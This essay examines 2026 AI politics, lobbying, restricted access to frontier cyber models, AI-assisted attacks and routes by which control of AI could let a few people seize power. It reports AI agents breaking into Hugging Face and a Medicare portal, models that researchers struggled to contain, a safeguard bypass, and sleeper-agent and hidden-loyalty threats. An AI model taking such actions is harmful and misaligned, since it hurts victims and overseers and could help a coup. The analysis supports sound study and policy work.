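After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among these races, they spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

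AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress over the whole campaign, according to a tally that Stan cites, and most of the Republicans they supported in the closest races lost. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that AI and cryptocurrency groups together had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But the cryptocurrency industry spent $170 million of the groups' combined $250 million, White (2026) later calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

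These results are weak evidence about how much AI money can influence politics. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Wins in safe seats are weak evidence too, because those candidates were going to win anyway. Donations may also work by frightening politicians before anyone votes. Still, OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had more reason than most to want AI money in politics to succeed, said in October that it was clearly not working.

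On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements in total from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running these advertisements, so its claim that the message wins elections needs independent support, but the increase in advertisements is too large to dismiss.

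Most of those advertisements were about the cost of living and political corruption, though some warned of AI's dangers. These opponents look more like Chen's uninsured households than like wealthy people worried about extinction. Their opposition may also do little to reduce the danger, because a town that refuses a data centre protects its own water and electricity, but the company can build the same machines somewhere else.

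### What the industry has asked governments for

#### One national rulebook

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal law that pre-empts, or overrides, state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the campaign as an effort to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them. Companies have a reasonable complaint, because complying with fifty different laws is expensive and a model released in one state is usually available in all of them.

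The effect of pre-emption depends on the federal law that comes with it. A strong law would bind every American developer, which no state can do, while a weak one would mainly remove existing state rules. At the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. States were still passing laws, mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions.

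#### Two letters in July

In July 2026 people in the industry published two open letters within four days. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations signed the first, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July, calling for wider use of open-weight models. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including investment firms and defence companies. In the second, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading developers asked for help with a coordinated slowdown.

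Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the letters would lead to the same outcome, in which open models spread AI through the whole economy while a few companies keep the most powerful systems and help write the rules for them. This is a fair warning about how governments might carry out a slowdown, since they would need developers' expertise to define what is dangerous.

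But the two groups had different incentives. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computers, so both profit when more organisations run AI, whoever made the model. The employees were asking for a slowdown that would probably reduce the value of their shares and limit their work. Theirs is the clearest request for restraint from inside the industry, but no company signed it.

#### The White House commitment

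The heads of the companies settled for much less. On 29 September Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Public concern had grown after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

The companies agreed to take four voluntary steps: put internal controls on their models, make a team responsible for preventing unintended intrusions, hire an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time.

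Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball points out that it came with no enforcement mechanism. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) adds that no public authority will receive the auditors' reports. A company could therefore learn from an audit that its controls had failed and continue without telling anyone.

The commitment doesn't limit what anyone may build or who may use it, so it is neither restraint nor exclusive access. But it bears on Grace's question about what would stop such powerful people from arranging a mutual pause. Most of the people whose agreement a pause would need, at least in the United States, met with a president who could have helped them enforce one, and they agreed to hire auditors. Trump's opposition to limits is part of the reason they went no further, but nothing in the published commitment suggests that the companies had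 asked him for more as a group.

Görgen reports that Amodei separately brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks the day before the lunch. Since July, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a private body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Its duties would include deciding how companies report incidents. Görgen objects to OpenAI helping to write those rules because it learned in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal but didn't tell the government until 10 September.

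### Are the warnings a bid for favourable rules?

If the leading developers wrote the standards and governments then made them compulsory, the result would resemble what Marc Andreessen warned about in a June 2023 essay. He compared supporters of AI regulation to the two groups who called for Prohibition, America's ban on alcohol. The "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, while the "Bootleggers" were criminals who would get rich selling it illegally (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen thought AI had both, and wrote that some executives wanted "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competitors (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023).

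Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $10 million a year on audits. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on audits, but a startup with $20 million would spend half. The large company would profit from the law if it drove out competitors who were costing the company more than $10 million a year. Lawmakers can prevent most of this by applying the rule only to companies that train frontier models, so the details of a proposal are better evidence of capture than a large company's support for it.

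Andreessen expected large AI companies to seek regulation to protect themselves from startups. Three years later, OpenAI's president was one of the main donors, alongside Andreessen himself, to a campaign against regulation, which makes the theory harder to believe in its original form. Andreessen also invests in AI startups, so he stands to profit from light rules. That doesn't make him wrong, but anyone who judges AI executives by what they stand to gain should judge him the same way.

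The public statements of technology executives also fit the theory badly. If fear of extinction helped large companies, their leaders should encourage it, but for years most of them played it down. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called it overhyped in 2018. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk was the exception among the heads of the largest companies.

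Altman's statements changed in a way the theory would not predict. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In September 2024, when OpenAI was large enough to benefit from rules that kept out competitors, he published a blog post about the future of AI that did not mention extinction. That year Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules, and the governor vetoed it.

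This evidence is stronger against a conspiracy of the whole industry than against self-interest at any one company, since we can't infer Amodei's motives from Bezos's lack of concern. OpenAI may have gained from talking about extinction in its early years, when a reputation for taking safety seriously could attract researchers and donors, and then dropped the subject once it had other ways to attract them. Altman's public position has moved again since the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and the next day he said that the company was pacing its progress.

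The charge fits Anthropic best, because it warns the loudest and funds a campaign for regulation, but even there the evidence is mixed. Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, and a company that mainly wanted government favours would have been unlikely to fight the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. But a rule that slowed every developer equally would cost Anthropic some sales while making it harder for weaker rivals to catch up. Amodei could be both a Baptist and a Bootlegger, sincerely wanting such a rule for safety's sake while also profiting from it.

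In November 2026 Anthropic faced nearly the opposite accusation. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories object that the company warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, not that it invented the danger. According to The Next Web, they include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

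The number of signatures shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the signatories disagree about what it should do. Some are safety researchers who want AI development to slow down, while others are accelerationists who want it to speed up. Anthropic's delay to its next training run could satisfy only the safety researchers, and only in part. They could still consider a company dangerous if it gained nothing from regulation, because they think the danger comes from the models it keeps building.

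## Who is protected and who is exposed when the strongest models are restricted

While politicians and companies argued over AI rules in 2026, developers and the US government were already deciding who could use the strongest models. Most of their decisions created exclusive access, because the developer kept using a model it withheld from others. Supporters hope this will keep dangerous tools from criminals while trusted organisations use them to make everyone safer. If it does, people without access are safer too, so premise 4 can hold even without restraint. Otherwise, those people face attacks without the best defence.

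### Ways of restricting access

Anthropic sells its Claude Mythos models, its strongest for cybersecurity and biology research, only to organisations it has vetted. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned to release Astra broadly but to let only trusted testers use its strongest cyber abilities at first.

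A developer can also keep a model for its own staff. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that employees used heavily for coding, running AI agents and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental versions that it doesn't intend to sell, so it didn't necessarily withhold this one as too dangerous to release.

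Governments sometimes decide who can use the strongest models. In June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

All these restrictions depend on the developer withholding the model's weights. Customers send requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off. Anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the safeguards and pass on copies.

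| Restriction | Who decides | Who gets the model | Who goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers (Mythos) | The developer | Organisations that pass its checks | Criminals, and defenders it hasn't approved |
| Staged release (Astra) | The developer | Everyone, but trusted testers get the riskiest abilities first | The public, for those abilities |
| Internal use only (Model 2) | The developer | Its own staff | Everyone else |
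| Government control (the June ban) | The US government | Whoever the government allows | Foreigners and, in practice, every customer for a time |
| Withheld weights (most leading American models) | The developer | Customers, as a service | Anyone who needs to run or alter the model independently |

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing*, the page introducing the programme, lists eleven launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four make hardware (Nvidia, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom) and two sell security (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build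 or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The listed price was $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

Ten of the eleven partners are large businesses, and the other is the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Starting with such companies made sense because a flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's software exposes everyone who uses it, so fixing it helps far more people than fixing one clinic's records system. But it also meant that the organisations that could most easily have paid for protection received it first.

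In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had not released the model to everyone because no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. Without them, it said, a release would make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to attack flawed software.

#### What the partners found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

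Anthropic had an interest in making Mythos Preview look valuable, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also tested it. The institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. At that rate, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, about 2 percent of the likely total.

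Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since most of the usual 90-day disclosure period remained. But some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Over three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. An organisation's ability to fix flaws may therefore matter as much as its access to the strongest model.

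#### Wider access and a sudden ban

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The project's roughly 200 members made up no more than 0.1 percent of that number.

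In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. Within ten days, however, it put a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as hacking. It released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a general way around them, though it expected that someone eventually would.

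On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

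Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent legal process for blocking unsafe releases, which this order lacked.

Access returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that by 27 June Anthropic had approval to restore some access to Mythos 5, and that it began with a group of American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

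Foreign defenders thus waited longer than some American ones to get Mythos 5 back. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so the interruption probably did little damage to their security. But they learned from it that a foreign government could remove their tools in an evening.

#### The terms by November

Anthropic later replaced the small invited group with something closer to an application process, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply through verification programmes. The price has fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68 percent less than Mythos Preview cost. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse, which may put off organisations with confidential records.

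Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, and the gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Ordinary users therefore lose very little on that kind of work. They presumably lose much more in cybersecurity, where an ordinary user may be a small company's only technician.

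### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Anthropic has since become more restrictive with its newest models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Amodei wrote that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require.

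This pause is separate from the six-week training delay, and by itself it doesn't stop Anthropic from using the models. But Amodei added that the company had limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. That is closer to restraint, because even the company that held the dangerous system could use it less.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the best internal models could be safely released, and that researchers had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at both companies.

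OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model, and that it might hold back even when that was costly. Anonymous sources can't establish how many employees share these fears, but neither company dismissed them in its reply.

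Anthropic's point is correct, and the July attack on Hugging Face illustrates it. Mills reports that an unreleased model was responsible. The attack did not require a customer to misuse the model, and Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI should take that risk.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to know what to defend against. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours spread in late November that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hasn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts dismissed some of the claims as probably overblown. If the rumours were true, every bank would need to know, but few could find out for themselves.

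Mills describes a proposal to keep frontier models inside the companies that build them and let outsiders use them through products for business, science and mathematics. A hospital might then get a useful medical tool without giving anyone outside the company a model that can hack its systems. The developer would still choose which products to build, and would probably build first for customers who can pay.

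### The attacks of autumn 2026

Many new software flaws were discovered in the months after Mythos Preview appeared. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. But Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the computer it has broken into, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the systems that run its wards.

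In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. As of early November, experts had seen no matching rise in attackers exploiting newly discovered vulnerabilities.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software that security teams had built to test their own defences. They combined it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. They exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.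 The two November statements are compatible if criminals were mostly using AI against old weaknesses rather than the flaws that defenders had just found.

Figures from Japan suggest that the rise was large. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count also includes breaches that don't, and organisations may have become better at noticing and reporting intrusions. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek.

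#### The PHP flaws

In October, security researchers' use of AI nearly backfired publicly. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. The Next Web reported that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

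By 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but not the mass exploitation that had been feared.

This episode supports giving capable models to defenders, who found the flaws before criminals were known to be using them. It also shows how a discovery can endanger people who had no part in it, because once a fix is public, an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The BBC has engineers who can respond at once, but a village shop may depend on a web designer it last hired three years ago.

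### What the restrictions prevented

Restricting Mythos did not prevent the autumn rise in attacks, since the NCSC found that attackers were getting by with open models and resold access. We can only infer whether the restriction made the attacks less severe. The attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, as criminals without the strongest models probably would. But criminals with those models might do the same if the familiar weaknesses were easy enough to exploit.

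The strongest models can do more than these attacks required. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models recently solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The result supports the view that wider access would be dangerous, although a test network has no security team trying to remove the intruder.

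Resold access is a different problem. A developer can check a few hundred Mythos customers individually, but not the hundreds of millions of people who use its public models. Some accounts will end up with resellers, so the developer has to rely mostly on safeguards and monitoring.

Small organisations got some protection without access to Mythos. A clinic whose computers run Firefox benefited from Mozilla's 271 repairs as soon as the browser updated. The clinic got no such protection for software that no Glasswing partner maintains, or for an old server that nobody updates. It could use Fable or another public model for help, but would still need someone with the time and skill to act on the advice.

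Anthropic's way of choosing partners may have left poorer countries worse off. It favoured organisations whose failure could cause the largest disasters, and these tend to be global software companies. Few countries have 100 million people, so a national water company in a small country could never affect that many, however badly its customers needed protection. Fixes to the global companies' software do reach users in other countries, though, and Anthropic said it intended to expand much further abroad.

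None of this establishes that small organisations or poorer countries suffered more successful attacks because they lacked access to the restricted models. Many would have been easier targets even without the restrictions. Measuring the effect of access would require comparing similar organisations with and without it.

### The dispute over open and restricted access

The main argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time to repair as much software as they can. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. On that estimate, defenders had until sometime between December 2026 and June 2027. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Since Chinese developers release many of their models openly, the defenders'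 head start may not last much longer than that.

Sam Altman defended delay on similar grounds when OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI #179 Part 2*, where one heading reads "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". The attacks with open models are some evidence for his view, because no developer could cut those attackers off.

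Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face and one of the best-known defenders of openness, told a US House committee in June 2023 that open-source AI spreads the economic gains by letting hundreds of thousands of small companies build with it, and that openness makes developers more accountable. His company hosts open models, so it benefits when people use them. The companies behind the July letter in favour of open weights also had commercial reasons to support openness.

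The June ban gives Delangue's side a stronger argument than the economic one. Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable overnight, but nobody could have taken away an open model that those customers were already running on their own computers. A ministry in a poor country might reasonably prefer a weaker model it can keep to a stronger one that the US government or a company in San Francisco can switch off.

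Private judgement about danger can also look arbitrary. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that, in the week OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic said its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By November, Anthropic had paused general releases too. Both companies may have judged well each time, but the people exposed to the models had no part in the decisions.

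Handing the decision to officials removes the problem only if they follow known rules. Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga and an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios in June that he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build on "a moving target". In the same article, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the startup founder Siméon Campos warned that AI companies might game the tests such rules depend on. A regulator could make that harder by keeping some tests secret.

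#### What would settle it

Both sides make measurable claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals attack small clinics. Each breaks into ten clinics a year using the strongest model, but only four using a free open model, or six if open models improve. A clinic that uses the strongest model prevents half the break-ins it would otherwise suffer.

| Who has the strongest model | Break-ins a year if the open model allows 4 per criminal | Break-ins a year if it allows 6 |
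|---|---|---|
| Everyone, and every clinic uses it | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Everyone, but one clinic in five uses it | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Neither criminals nor clinics | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Every clinic, but no criminals | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Giving everyone access to the model is better than withholding it from both groups only if most clinics would use it and open models are already nearly as dangerous. Giving access to clinics alone is best in both columns, but the developer would have to vet an enormous number of small organisations and prevent resellers from getting their accounts.

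The AI Security Institute could measure the first quantity by running the same simulated attacks with the best open models and with restricted ones. Investigators could help by recording which model attackers used in each real case and how they got it. A large gap between the models would strengthen the case for restriction.

Anthropic could help measure how much access to restricted models helps small defenders such as clinics. If it has more suitable applicants than it can admit at once, it could admit them in an order chosen by lottery, then compare break-ins and repair times between those admitted early and those still waiting. If the clinics admitted early did no better, lack of access would be a smaller injustice than it seems, and money for technicians would probably do more good.

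When an open model as capable as Mythos arrives, it will more strictly test whether restriction has limited attacks. If attacks through previously unknown flaws then rise sharply, restriction had probably been limiting them. If they don't, the result will be harder to interpret, because criminals may never have needed such a model, or defenders may have used their head start well.

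## How control of AI could let a few people seize power

When a company or government keeps the strongest AI away from criminals, the few people who run that company or government still have it. If the AI became capable enough, they might use it to take over a country. Premise 4 would then fail, because a restriction meant to protect everyone would have left the public under the control of the few people who had the AI.

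Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which they wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could prepare for very advanced AI. They think that leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

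### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to produce what he taxes. Any of them may refuse, so he has to be careful what he asks. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this constraint by letting a leader replace these people with AI systems that obey him.

Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter has to approach people who may report him. Suppose a plot depends on the silence of 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If the plotter instead uses 1,000 copies of one AI system that has the same 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, the copies will probably all behave alike, so he has about a 99 percent chance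 of keeping it secret.

Real soldiers influence one another, which is partly why some coups succeed. But if developers train the system to refuse such orders reliably, all 1,000 copies will refuse. How a few companies train their models could then matter as much as whether the soldiers in a whole army would refuse.

The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that a single AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Since AI doesn't sleep or take holidays, those copies could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. AI has become much better at hacking since Forethought published this in April 2025, but armies still consist mostly of people. A plotter would not have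 to automate a whole army, though. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other forces did not intervene.

### AI that openly obeys one leader

In the simplest route to a coup, an institution openly replaces its staff with AI systems that put one leader's orders first, a trait Forethought calls singular loyalty. A company might replace its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, after managers reject stricter ethical limits as bad for productivity. An army facing a hostile rival might rush to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without a clear rule for when the two conflict. Or a popular president might replace officials with AI that follows presidential directives and makes only minimal legal checks.

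These leaders could make the change without planning a coup. Most leaders would like their staff to be more obedient, and it is hard to write a better rule for an AI than obedience. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal, and the AI has to follow somebody. Generals may not trust a weapon to decide which of their orders are lawful. This is reasonable, because an AI system that acts on its own judgement is harder to correct when that judgement is bad.

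Obedient AI could also make repression much cheaper. The economist Lionel Page (2026) notes in *AI and democracy* that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near the end of its existence, or one for every 57 of the country's 16 million people. Watching the United States as closely would take about 6 million people, but AI agents could do it at a fraction of the cost. Page cites a study which found that local unrest in China increased the authorities' demand for facial recognition technology.

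Forethought recommends that developers' model specs, the published rules for how their AI should behave, require AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Several independent groups should test whether it does. Forethought also recommends that governments forbid official AI from serving partisan interests, buy military AI from several suppliers, and make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

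That last safeguard seems the most dependable, because it works even if the AI obeys orders it should refuse. But it would be hard to introduce in a country like the United States, where the constitution makes the president commander-in-chief of all the armed forces and few presidents would want to give up part of that authority.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for one person. Forethought thinks executives at the leading AI companies are best placed to arrange this. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, an executive could have them make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty to the next. The army might eventually buy such a system without knowing about its hidden loyalty.

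Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide an aim until a chosen moment. In 2025 Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to detect. Creating it also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed anyone trying to put it into a major product. But fewer people will be watching as AI takes over the research. Detection methods will improve too, though auditors may still miss a hidden loyalty if the company has much stronger AI than they do.

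To prevent hidden loyalties, Forethought recommends that auditors examine a company's models, training data and code, and that the company's security rules bind senior executives as well as junior staff. AI systems that do research should refuse to build in hidden loyalties. These checks have to start inside the company, because a system may be designed to pass the tests an army runs on the finished product. Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators the same level of access as an employee could help if it covers the AI systems Anthropic uses for its own research.

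If an army bought its AI systems from several suppliers, a hidden loyalty that auditors missed would affect only part of its forces. The benefit disappears if all the suppliers build on the same underlying model.

### Exclusive access to powerful capabilities

A small group with far better AI than everyone else might be able to seize power without AI inside the army. It could hack military systems, develop new weapons in secret or get superhuman advice on how to outmanoeuvre its opponents.

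Forethought expects fewer organisations to develop frontier AI as training costs rise. The first company to automate AI research might also pull far ahead, or a government might merge the leading projects to keep them secure. Within each organisation, fewer people may have full access to the best models. Managers will probably restrict even their own employees' access to the most dangerous abilities, but a chief executive could insist on an exemption. If AI replaces the researchers, only the leaders may still have access.

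Some of this has begun. Anthropic sells Mythos only to vetted customers and has paused the general release of newer models. But no developer has a long lead. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. She worries that this balance may not last once AI greatly speeds up AI research. She argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Anyone without a comparable system would then have little defence against the leader.

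Forethought wants companies to tell outsiders what their internal models can do and how they use their computing power. It also wants several independent groups to have access to the same capabilities. Hadshar has suggested giving the best AI to several branches of government, according to a summary of her December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. A parliament or court could use the AI as a service, so nobody would have to publish the model's weights. But each additional group with access gives criminals or foreign spies another place to steal the AI from.

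A leader close to seizing power could try to abolish all these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this, but replies that a single person can't remove some of them, such as government oversight of a company. Safeguards may also deter people who would consider a coup only if it looked easy.

### Slower routes through wealth and information

In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar considers how a few people could end up making all the important decisions without a coup. They might become rich enough to influence or bypass governments, or gain so much control over information that other people no longer understand what is happening. She thinks these processes would reinforce each other and make an outright seizure of power easier.

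Advanced AI could let wealth buy more power than it does now, because rich people would need less cooperation from workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such organizations have to persuade these workers that the work is at least acceptable, but someone with an AI workforce would only have to pay for the AI. Workers might also lose bargaining power even if no one plotted against them.

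Hadshar illustrates the slower route with a fictional company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The American government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president later proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the country's AI compute, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger is in the national interest, because Apex or its merger partner built those advisers too. By 2035 the executives could take control openly, but they don't need to.

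The story depends on two companies supplying nearly all the advice people receive. Today people can choose among many models, including open-weight ones that no company can alter after release. Page also thinks AI could help citizens hold politicians to account. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which those who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true information from false. In Brazil, activists have used software called Rosie since 2016 to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

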